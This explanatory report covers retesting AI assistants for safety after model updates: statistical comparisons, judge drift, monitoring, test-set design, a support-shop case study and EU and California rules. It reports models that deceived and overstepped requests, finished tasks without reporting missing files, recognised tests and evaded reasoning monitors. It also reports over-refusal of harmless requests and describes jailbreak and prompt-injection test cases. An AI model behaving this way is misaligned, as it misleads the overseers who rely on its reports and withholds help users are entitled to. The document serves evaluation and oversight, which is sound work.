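A deployer can estimate how often results will differ without an update by rerunning the old version or testing a near-identical build, such as Kaya's 8-bit ones. With random sampling, results differed on 15.1% of prompts between two runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B and on 18.1% between the original and its 4-bit build, so most of the differences in the second comparison would have occurred without quantization.

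If rerunning the old version in the 500-prompt example changed 20 labels, ten in each direction, 20 changes after an update would not be unusual. The split of 16 to 4 would still be evidence of a loss, because random variation should change about as many labels in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test can't rule out a temporary server fault that affected only the new version's run, so an important comparison is worth repeating on another day.

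### Judges that make mistakes

A judge can create a significant difference between two equally safe models if it misreads one model's replies more often. Let *p* be the failure rate that the judge reports, *q₁* the share of real failures that it catches, and *q₀* the share of safe replies that it correctly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

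$$\text{true rate} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge in the example catches 90% of failures and correctly passes 99% of safe replies. The corrected failure rates are then 1.1% for the old version and 3.8% for the new one, so the loss is real. But if the new version writes in a different style, the judge might correctly pass only 97% of its safe replies. The new version's corrected rate would then be 1.6%, and most of the apparent loss would disappear.

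The deployer can estimate *q₀* and *q₁* by having people label a sample of each version's replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to include the uncertainty from that sample in the final interval. The sample may have to be large, since reliably telling 97% from 99% takes over 700 safe replies from each version.

Reading the replies that changed takes less work. The example has only 20 such prompts, so a person can read all 40 replies, ideally without knowing which version wrote them. Kaya did this for 101 prompts on which the judge had labelled the replies of Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit build differently. By Kaya's own labels, only 43 of these pairs really differed. The 4-bit build gave the harmful reply in 34 of them and the original in nine. More than half of the changes were therefore judge errors or disagreements about definitions, but the remaining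 pairs were stronger evidence of a loss than the judge's labels had been. Kaya also read a random sample of the other pairs, because a judge can miss the same failure in both versions.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on which model it is judging. One standard judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct harmful requests and 58% of those from a Gemma model with 27 billion weights. These cases were unusually hard because people had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem, since on some topics they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

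### Judges that change

The judge is often a hosted model, so its provider can update it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still distinguished good proposals from bad ones. The new Mistral model remained usable for judging code, so a judge that works in one field may fail in another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five updates to judges of student essays, and none passed an equivalence test. Neither study concerned safety, but safety judges are often the same kinds of general-purpose model.

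For a one-off comparison, the solution is to save the old version's replies and have the current judge label both those and the new version's replies. For continuous monitoring, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, recommends *anchors*, a fixed set of human-labelled replies that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The replies never change, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed.

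Li tested this by replacing one Gemini judge with another that was slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five ordinary items, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on the main data set. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 items, it detected the change in only four. Li also gave a judge stricter instructions, which made an unchanged product appear to get worse. The monitor correctly attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it allowed extra time for the anchors to trigger an alarm.

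### Tests that stop measuring safety

A test set is *saturated* if nearly every model passes it. Prompts that both versions refuse do not help determine which version is safer. For McNemar's test to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, the result must change on at least six prompts, and if it changes on only six, all must change in the same direction. A saturated set can still reveal a large loss of safety, but detecting smaller losses requires harder prompts.

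Published prompts can also leak into training data, so a new version may refuse those exact requests without being safer in general. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. If the new version improves on the permanent set but not on new prompts of similar difficulty, the deployer should suspect a leak. The permanent set is still useful because scores on different prompts are hard to compare over time.

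A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. This would distort a comparison most if the new version recognised tests more often than the old one, because it would then look safer without being safer. Statistics can't correct for this, since more replies to recognisable prompts only give a more precise measure of behaviour under test. Prompts modelled on the deployer's real traffic should be harder to recognise, and the deployer can also check a sample of live replies.

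### Watching a live system

A deployer can watch for later changes by sending a fixed set of probe prompts every day. *PRISM* (2026), a tool for business chatbots, reruns its whole test suite daily and treats any new test failure as a sign of drift. This rule reacts quickly but can raise many false alarms. If each of 200 probes has a 0.5% chance of failing on a given day, at least one will fail on about 63% of days even if the system hasn't changed.

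Live traffic includes requests missing from the probes. Refusals are fairly easy to count, but measuring over-refusal means checking which refused requests were harmless. Harmful replies are usually too rare to find by random sampling. At the 0.07% rate that OpenAI forecast for one kind of violation in ChatGPT, a deployer would have to check about 14,000 turns to find ten.

Frequent checks also create a problem of *multiple testing*. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour, produces an average of 438 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.05). Li found that a common practice, repeating a test on the most recent scores after each new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Testing many categories has the same effect. With 20 independent kinds of harm, each tested at the same 5% rate, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" loss is 64% even if the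 model is unchanged.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For hourly tests over a year, the p-value would have to be below 0.000006. Chauvin and colleagues were similarly strict in their hourly monitoring, requiring a jump of 12 standard deviations. Both rules prevent most false alarms but miss small changes.

*Control charts*, which factories use to monitor production, can detect small changes that persist. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the excess over a reference value *k* and raises an alarm when the total *S* passes a limit *h*:

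$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Suppose a system normally fails about 10 of its daily probes, and the deployer wants to detect a rise to 14. A sensible *k* is 12, halfway between the two, and *h* can also be 12:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

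The chart raises an alarm on day 9, although no single day's count is unusually high. A rule based on a single day's count, set at three standard deviations above the average, would have required 20 failures. If failures are independent, the chart gives a false alarm about once a year and takes about a week to detect a rise to 14 failures a day. But real probes tend to fail on the same prompts each day, so the deployer should set the alarm limit using records from a stable period.

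Li's monitor uses a newer method, the *e-process*, which works like a series of bets that something has changed. The stake starts at 1, and part of it is bet on each new score. If nothing has changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks it. On Li's main data set, the e-process detected the more lenient judge in 97% of runs, compared with 8% for a method related to CUSUM that was tuned to avoid false alarms. On a second data set, the figures were 83% and 40%. These tests used quality scores, so whether the e-process has the same advantage for refusal rates is still untested.

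### Did the model change, or did its users?

A live refusal rate can rise because users' requests change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose an assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If harmful requests grow from 1% to 3% of its traffic, the overall refusal rate nearly doubles, from 1.9% to 3.7%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports a similar effect in an unchanged model, whose measured performance fell as it was gradually given harder questions.

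Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists changes in users, retrieved documents, models and refusal policies as separate causes of drift. Fixed probes and anchors help to separate them, because users cannot affect either:

| Live refusal rate | Fixed probes | Human-labelled anchors | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Steady | Steady | Users are sending different requests |
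| Changes | Change | Steady | The model or its serving stack changed |
| Changes | Change | Change | The judge changed, possibly along with the model |
| Steady | Change | Steady | The system changed on requests that users seldom send |

The first row is the least certain, because the probes may not cover the kind of request that the update affected. The deployer can check by replaying a sample of older user requests through the current system and comparing the new replies with the saved ones. If the old snapshot is still available, it is better to send recent requests to both versions and use McNemar's test again.

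Tracking each type of request separately also reduces the effect of changes in the mix of requests, and it can reveal losses that an average hides. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell in a single topic, and a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the fall, but one that pooled all topics never did. Tracking more categories requires more tests and therefore a stricter threshold for each, so it makes sense to track only the categories in which a loss would matter most.

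## What should be tested again after an upgrade?

Upgrades are frequent, and few deployers can repeat every safety test after every change. OpenAI's index of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, lists two updates to GPT-6 Luna for October 2026 alone. Deployers therefore need a routine for *re-verification*, which means repeating safety tests on a changed system before relying on the earlier results.

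### Six steps

1. Record the old and new configurations in full: the exact model identifier, host, region, system prompt, tools, filters, temperature, reasoning setting and date. For a downloaded model, add the build, the chat template and the serving software. All of these can affect refusals, so without them nobody can later say which system passed the test.
2. Classify the change. A new filter and a new model put different behaviours at risk, so the kind of change determines which tests to run first.
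3. Test the served system, through the same route that users will take. The published weights are only one part of what produces a reply.
4. Give the old version the same prompts, and have the same judge label both sets of replies. Do this while the old version still runs, because nobody can collect new replies from it after it retires.
5. Release the new version to a small share of users. Real requests include some that no test set contains, and a small release limits the harm if the new version handles them badly.
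6. Keep the old version ready to take over again, together with its own system prompt and filters.

The record should also include the account that sent the tests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more cautiously when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk, according to the model's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI might flag an account that sends hundreds of jailbreaks, and the tester would then measure a more cautious model than ordinary customers use. Agreeing the test with the provider beforehand reduces that risk.

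Testing a system's layers separately can reveal weaknesses that a test of the whole served system misses. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, examined several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), all variants with the full production safeguards refused to help with evading biosecurity screening, but an early variant with the separate biological filters switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The early variant would have passed a test of the complete system, even though the filters accounted for nearly all of the refusals. Deployers usually can't switch off a provider's filters, but they can switch off their own in a test environment.

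### Which tests each change calls for

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers. Changes to the model layer alter the weights, through further training, distillation or quantization. The system layer is roughly the serving stack. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the API, and switches from one model to another during a conversation. Deployers need slightly finer categories to choose their tests:

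| Change | Compare with | Run first |
|---|---|---|
| New bit width or format | The uncompressed model | Direct harmful requests, borderline prompts, all languages in use |
| New distilled student | The model it replaces, and the student before distillation | The whole set |
| New snapshot | The old snapshot | The whole set |
| New system prompt | The same model with the old prompt | Operator instructions, jailbreaks, harmless look-alikes |
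| New or changed filter | The same system with the old filter | Requests that the filter should block, and harmless ones on the same topics |
| New host | The old host | A sample of every part, plus tool calls |

When the bit width changes, borderline prompts should be among the first tested, because rounding mostly changes close decisions. Kadadekar also tried to detect lost refusals without testing replies. He took four kinds of measurement from inside 17 uncompressed, AWQ and GPTQ models, including how certain the model was about its first token and how far its refusal direction had moved. None reliably distinguished the builds that had lost refusals from the others, so deployers still have to test the replies. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, but this was true in general and did not identify the dangerous builds.

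A new distilled model or snapshot needs the whole test set because any of its weights may differ from the old version's. Retesting only borderline prompts is not enough, since provider updates often change answers that the old version gave consistently.

When only a prompt or filter changes, testers should check for over-refusal right away, but general tests of the model can wait. GPT-6.2 came with stricter cybersecurity safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing. A security company should therefore start by testing whether the model still answers legitimate requests from the company's own work.

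A new host may serve the same weights at a different precision, with different filters or with faulty tool handling. Any of these differences could affect results in any part of the safety test suite, so running a small sample from each part is a good start.

### What belongs in the test set

These are the parts of a complete set, with examples for an online shop's support assistant:

| Part | Example | Problem it can reveal |
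|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | Write a message that tricks shoppers into giving up their passwords | Lost refusals |
| Known jailbreaks | An attack that worked on an earlier version | The return of an old weakness |
| Fresh jailbreaks | An attack written for this test | Protection that covers only familiar prompts |
| Harmless look-alikes | Which of your cleaning products must I never mix? | Over-refusal |
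| Operator instructions | A customer insists on a discount that the system prompt forbids | Weaker obedience to the operator |
| Tool permissions | A product review contains an order to issue a refund | Unauthorized actions |
| Long conversations | A customer becomes more distressed over 20 messages | Safety that fades with length |
| Past incidents | A real complaint, with personal details removed | A repeated mistake |

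Every part of the retest should include all the languages customers use, because quantization and distillation can weaken refusals more in some languages than in others.

OpenAI similarly combines known and new attacks. It tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds with automated attackers. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, the attackers could also probe the model and change their approach during a conversation. A fixed list of single prompts would miss attacks that succeed only after several attempts.

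Past incidents are in the test set because the old version failed on them, and some of those failures were due to chance. Even an equally safe replacement would probably do better on these cases, as the old version might on a second run. Incidents are useful as a checklist of mistakes that must not recur, but they can't show that the new version is safer overall.

### What providers test again

OpenAI publishes the most detailed account of what it repeats for an update. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety document for an October update to the two models, include:

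- disallowed content, with separate tests for users under 18 and for images
- single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, and prompt injection
- health questions and long simulated conversations about mental health
- factual errors in conversations of the kind that users had flagged
- obedience to restrictions and warnings
- deception, including whether the model admits that something blocked its work

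The document for the August update to GPT-5.6 had no section on the last two groups. That update was for ChatGPT, where most users were chatting rather than delegating tasks, so the difference may reflect the product as much as a change in policy. Still, the document had little information for agent developers about whether the model stays within its permissions.

Provider tests also leave gaps that a longer list of tests would not fill. OpenAI can't test a customer's system prompt, tools or refund rules. The August prompt injection test was also saturated. The new model scored 1.000 and its predecessors scored between 0.998 and 1.000, so customers can't tell from it which version would better resist instructions hidden in their product reviews.

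These internal tests can stop an upgrade. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. A more capable model can therefore be a worse choice than its predecessor for unsupervised work.

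### GPT-6.2 improved in some respects and got worse in others

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. They had passed its internal checks, but the results were mixed. The next table compares them with GPT-6 Astra, based on OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Mowshowitz's summary of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| Behaviour | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
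|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| Reporting obstacles, such as a missing file | Worse in two tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Fell during development, so OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests |
| Signs of recognizing a test (Astra) | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning (Astra) | Better at it in some tests |

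An average over these rows would be of little use. A company whose agent works overnight on its accounts might welcome the drop in improper actions, but would also need to know that the agent is more likely to finish a task without reporting that a file was missing. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming tool, substantially reduced these omissions. A customer who calls the model through the API would have to write similar instructions and test whether they work.

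The increase in test awareness also makes a good result harder to trust. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator quoted by the news site Transformer, concluded that GPT-6 Astra recognized tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. This concern applies most to staged scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and less to a shop's everyday questions.

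### Three triggers for testing again

Deployers and regulators also need a rule for when a change is large enough to require new tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change":

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
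| Drift | Replies to a large set of prompts move further than a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider knows when it has edited a filter and doesn't need to measure anything. It would have covered the changes to Claude Code's default reasoning level and system prompt in spring 2026. The drift trigger is for changes whose effects nobody predicted. It might have caught GPT-4o's sycophantic update, but only if the test prompts had included users seeking approval for bad ideas.

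Deployers can adopt the same triggers. A component change would call for a short test of the behaviours most at risk, and a significant change in refusals would call for a test of the whole set. However, deployers can act only on changes they hear about or detect. Eight of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's audit keep a public changelog, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in it.

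Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and don't settle which behaviours should count. They also acknowledge the more basic objection that a provider can tune its model to the test. If a 5-point fall in refusals on a fixed set of prompts requires a new evaluation, the provider has a reason to train on those prompts and may neglect others. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. A deployer's private test set also makes this kind of tuning harder, as long as the provider doesn't train on the requests it receives.

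Thresholds can also miss a series of small losses. Two updates that each lower refusals by 3 points would both stay under a 5-point limit, although together they lower refusals by 6 points. Testers can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version that passed the whole set, instead of with the version just before it.

### A support assistant whose snapshot is retiring

Suppose an online shop runs its support assistant on a pinned snapshot that the provider will shut down in three months. The shop has to switch, so it chooses a replacement and writes down the rules the new version must pass before it sees any test results. Otherwise it might relax a rule that the new version has just failed.

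| Part | Tests | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, half known and half fresh | 600 | Attack success must not rise by 3 points or more |
| Direct harmful requests | 300 | Attack success must not rise by 2 points or more |
| Harmless look-alikes | 1,000 | Over-refusal must not rise by 2 points or more |
| Operator instructions and tool permissions | 300 | No unauthorized refund or change of address |
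| Long conversations | 100 | No serious failure, after a person has read every flagged reply |
| Past incidents | 40 | All must pass |

For the first three rules, the whole 90% interval for the change has to lie below the limit. Each part has to pass separately, so a gain in one can't make up for a loss in another. The last three parts pass, and the others give these results:

| Part | Old version fails | New version fails | Change in points (90% interval) | Result |
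|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 48 of 600 (8.0%) | 21 of 600 (3.5%) | −4.5 (−6.3 to −2.7) | Pass |
| Direct harmful requests | 3 of 300 (1.0%) | 1 of 300 (0.3%) | −0.7 (−1.4 to +0.1) | Pass |
| Harmless look-alikes | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) | +3.0 (+1.9 to +4.1) | Fail |

The old version failed 63 of these 1,900 tests and the new one failed 64. Reporting only these totals would have hidden that the new version is much harder to jailbreak and refuses more than three times as many harmless requests.

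The shop can't switch yet under its own rules. A member of staff reads the 36 harmless requests that only the new version refused and finds that 27 of them are about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A customer who gets no answer might mix them, so the shop adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to answer safety questions about products in the catalogue.

The new prompt is also a change and could make the model easier to attack, so the shop runs the tests again. Staff wrote the fix after reading the original look-alikes, so testing on those would make it look better than it is. The shop instead uses another 1,000 that it had set aside. The old version refuses 11 of these and the new version refuses 19. If the new version refuses 14 that the old one answered, and answers 6 that the old one refused, over-refusal rose by 0.8 points, with an interval of 0.1 to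 1.5, which is within the limit. With the new prompt, the new version fails on 26 of the 600 jailbreaks, up from 21 but still far fewer than the old version's 48. If the other parts still pass, the shop can begin the release.

If the fix fails, the shop would need another replacement or a fallback by the date the old version is retired. It could accept the new version and transfer every refused customer to a human. If customers send 500 harmless requests that look harmful each week, a 3-point rise in the refusal rate means about 15 extra transfers, which a small support team can handle. This fallback would be harder to accept if over-refusal had improved but jailbreak resistance had fallen, because staff can help a refused customer but may not notice a successful attack. A poison helpline might reasonably treat over-refusal as the more serious problem.

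### Staged release and the way back

Before switching to the new version, the deployer can run it on recent requests and read its replies without sending them. OpenAI did something similar in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The deployer also has to simulate the tools, or the test might take real actions, such as issuing refunds.

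The next stage is to release the new version to a few customers. Suppose the shop handles 20,000 conversations a day and sends a random 5% of customers to the new version. If that version makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 1,000, it will make about one a day, instead of the 20 it would make in a full release. The shop should assign whole customers, not single messages, so that nobody switches models halfway through a conversation. Comparing these customers with others who use the old version on the same days rules out most effects of changing demand.

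A small release can reveal common problems fairly quickly. To notice a rise in the overall refusal rate from 2% to 3%, the shop needs about 3,800 conversations with each version, which takes four days at 1,000 a day. Measuring rare harmful replies would take far longer, so a week without visible problems doesn't replace the jailbreak tests.

The shop should decide in advance what would make it return to the old model, such as any unauthorized refund or a refusal rate above a set level, and who can make that decision at night. It should also rehearse the switch, since even OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o. If staff have rewritten the system prompt for the new model, they will need to restore the old prompt as well as the old model name.

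A deployer can return to the old snapshot only while it still exists. With three months' notice, the shop could test in the first month, release in stages in the second and keep the third in case it needs to switch back. A deployer who starts in the last week will have no old version to return to if the new one fails. A deployer who runs the model on its own hardware can keep the old files for as long as it likes.

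### What the tests cost

API charges are a small part of the cost. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives the price of GPT-6.2 Sol as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the shop's single-turn tests average 1,500 tokens of input and 400 of output, each costs 0.7 cents:

$$\frac{1{,}500 \times \$2 + 400 \times \$10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.007$$

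All 2,240 of them cost about $16. The 100 long conversations, with 20 replies each and an average input of 6,000 tokens, add about $32. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token, so the whole run would cost about $190. Using Astra as the judge, at 2,000 tokens in and 100 out for each reply, adds roughly $85.

People's time costs more. Labels changed on 85 of the jailbreak and look-alike prompts, and reading each pair of replies for two minutes takes almost three hours in total. Writing the prompts takes even longer, especially new jailbreaks and look-alikes in several languages. But most of the prompts can be reused for the next upgrade, so the first test takes the most work.

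A small business may be able to test only 100 prompts. It should use them to test what its provider can't, such as its own operator instructions, tool permissions, past incidents and common harmless questions, and rely on the provider's published results for general harms. Even if the assistant passes all 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and the provider may have tested a different configuration. The business can compensate by limiting what the assistant can do. If a person has to approve every refund, for example, a missed weakness does much less damage. Businesses with similar assistants could also share the cost of a private test set.

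### Systems that keep learning

The procedure assumes that the new version stays the same after it passes. That would no longer hold under *continual learning*, in which a model's weights change as people use it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, distinguishes this from chatbots that remember earlier conversations or look up documents. Those systems add text to the prompt without changing the weights. An operator can therefore delete a harmful document, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful learned behaviour from the weights.

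Oxford AIGI illustrates the danger with an imaginary programming assistant that learns from user satisfaction. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. The assistant gradually learns that giving in to these objections usually pleases people, so it becomes easier to misuse even though nobody has attacked it. Its knowledge can also change, for example if it learns new ways to exploit software from legitimate researchers.

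Testing such a system constantly is an obvious answer, but the tests could become part of what it learns from. It might learn to behave well on test prompts rather than in general. Oxford AIGI suggests several other safeguards:

- *Drift bounds* limit how far the system may move from the version that passed, and trigger new tests beyond that point.
- *Update logs* record what the system learned, so that investigators can trace a change in behaviour.
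- *Compartmentalization* keeps the parts responsible for safety fixed while other parts learn.
- *Continuous certification* replaces a single approval with ongoing monitoring.

None of these is ready for use. Compartmentalization looks especially difficult, because the same weights hold a model's abilities and its safety training. Oxford AIGI also hopes that researchers will learn to check whether the mechanisms behind refusal survive each update. Kadadekar could not identify unsafe quantized builds from four internal measurements, which suggests that such checks are not yet close to replacing tests of behaviour.

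In January 2026, Oxford AIGI thought continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for frontier models. A deployer who wants a system that learns can avoid much of the problem by letting a separate copy learn, freezing it at intervals and putting each frozen copy through the six steps before release. Users get improvements later than they would from a system that learns live, but every version they use has passed a test. For assistants that only store memories, the deployer should run some of the tests with several months of typical memories loaded, because an assistant may behave differently in an empty account than in one a customer has used all year.

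## What do laws and company safety frameworks require when a model changes?

The law often lets a shop decide when to retest its assistant. Laws and company safety frameworks create new duties mainly when a change goes beyond what the original assessment planned for, uses a lot of computation or makes the model more capable. A change that meets none of these conditions can still make a model answer many requests it used to refuse.

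### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates both AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and the general-purpose models inside them. Its strictest rules for systems cover *high-risk* uses, including some in employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before releasing it, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

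*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a later change counts as a *substantial modification* under Article 3(23) when it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, this applies even if the current deployer continues to use it. EU product guidance lets the provider skip tests of anything the change did not affect.

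Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's legal duties. The original provider must then share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing where needed.

A customer can also become a provider by changing only a system's purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company connects a general chatbot to a recruiting tool, sends it CVs with a prompt template and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company is now the provider of a high-risk system, even though the weights haven't changed. It is less clear whether the company would also be a provider if staff used the chatbot to summarize CVs and then ranked the candidates themselves.

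Updates from a supplier are also hard to classify. If the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces the language model inside it with a newer one, the classification depends, according to Schnurr, on whether the initial assessment anticipated such a change. A provider can therefore avoid later assessments by defining the first one broadly. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how to classify such changes. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, such as distillation, reconfigured filters and system prompts that unlock new capabilities, but does not include quantization among the examples.

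The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

### One third of the original training compute

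Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's general-purpose model can count as the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that this requires a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The guidelines' indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

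A common estimate of training compute *C*, in arithmetic operations, multiplies the number of weights *N* by the number of training tokens *D*:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would have taken about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. These are rough figures for three changes to that model:

| Change | Extra operations | Share of the threshold |
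|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ conversion, calibrated on 128 texts of 2,048 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.000002% |
| Distillation on 800,000 teacher replies of 5,000 tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.08% |
| New system prompt | 0 | 0% |

The GPTQ figure covers running the calibration text through the model, which is not training. The distillation figure assumes one pass through the data. Adding the compute used to generate the teacher model's replies would not bring the distillation figure close to the threshold.

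Quantization, distillation and silent updates can all come with large differences in safety test results, as seen in Kadadekar's GPTQ builds, the distilled students and Claude Opus 5's two configurations. The amount of computation used to change a model is a reasonable sign of new abilities but a poor sign of lost refusals, because a model can stop refusing after very little training or none.

Orrick notes that criteria other than the threshold could also show a significant change, so a regulator might still act on a modification below the threshold if it greatly increased systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers become providers only if they exceed the threshold, and that most fine-tuning will not exceed it. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

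The treatment of a distilled student also depends on whether it was built from an existing model. If a company trains another developer's model on a teacher's replies, the one-third test applies to the model the company started from. A student with its own large pre-training run is a new model. It usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations, regardless of its teacher.

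Below the threshold, it is unclear who must update the model's documentation. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick recommends contracts that require reports and allow audits. Such terms are practical for a commercial licence but much harder to use for an open model that anyone can download and compress, because the developer could lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models by adding conditions.

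When the original provider changes its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model throughout its lifecycle. No threshold applies, and the provider must keep its documentation up to date. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

### When a provider must update its model report

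Providers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise to keep their model documentation current, including for updated versions of the same model. Those whose models pose systemic risks also submit a *model report* to the AI Office explaining why they consider those risks acceptable.

A signatory must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include material changes in a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its access to tools. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. Providers must also update the reports for the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such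 as when a model has not changed.

This rule comes closest, among the EU rules on model changes, to covering a model that stops refusing harmful requests. If a provider's own 4-bit version began to help with biological weapons, the old explanation would no longer hold, however little computation the conversion took. A looser system prompt could have the same effect. But if the 4-bit version only became more willing to write letters that defraud pensioners, the provider could argue that systemic risk had not changed. The Code also binds only its signatories, so it does not cover a stranger who compresses the model and uploads the result.

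Another EU rule, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. It lists refusal training and filters as possible safeguards. For a model that produces images, losing refusals could therefore help make a new release illegal, even if the change used almost no computation.

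### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of *frontier models* to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

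The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law's duty concerns frontier models, which most AI systems do not use, so Ristea and Mavroudis describe it too broadly when they say developers must disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system.

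SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report. The law sets no numerical test for this. That avoids a fixed compute threshold, which could miss changes that take little compute, but it lets each company set its own criteria.

The three test cases would probably come out as follows:

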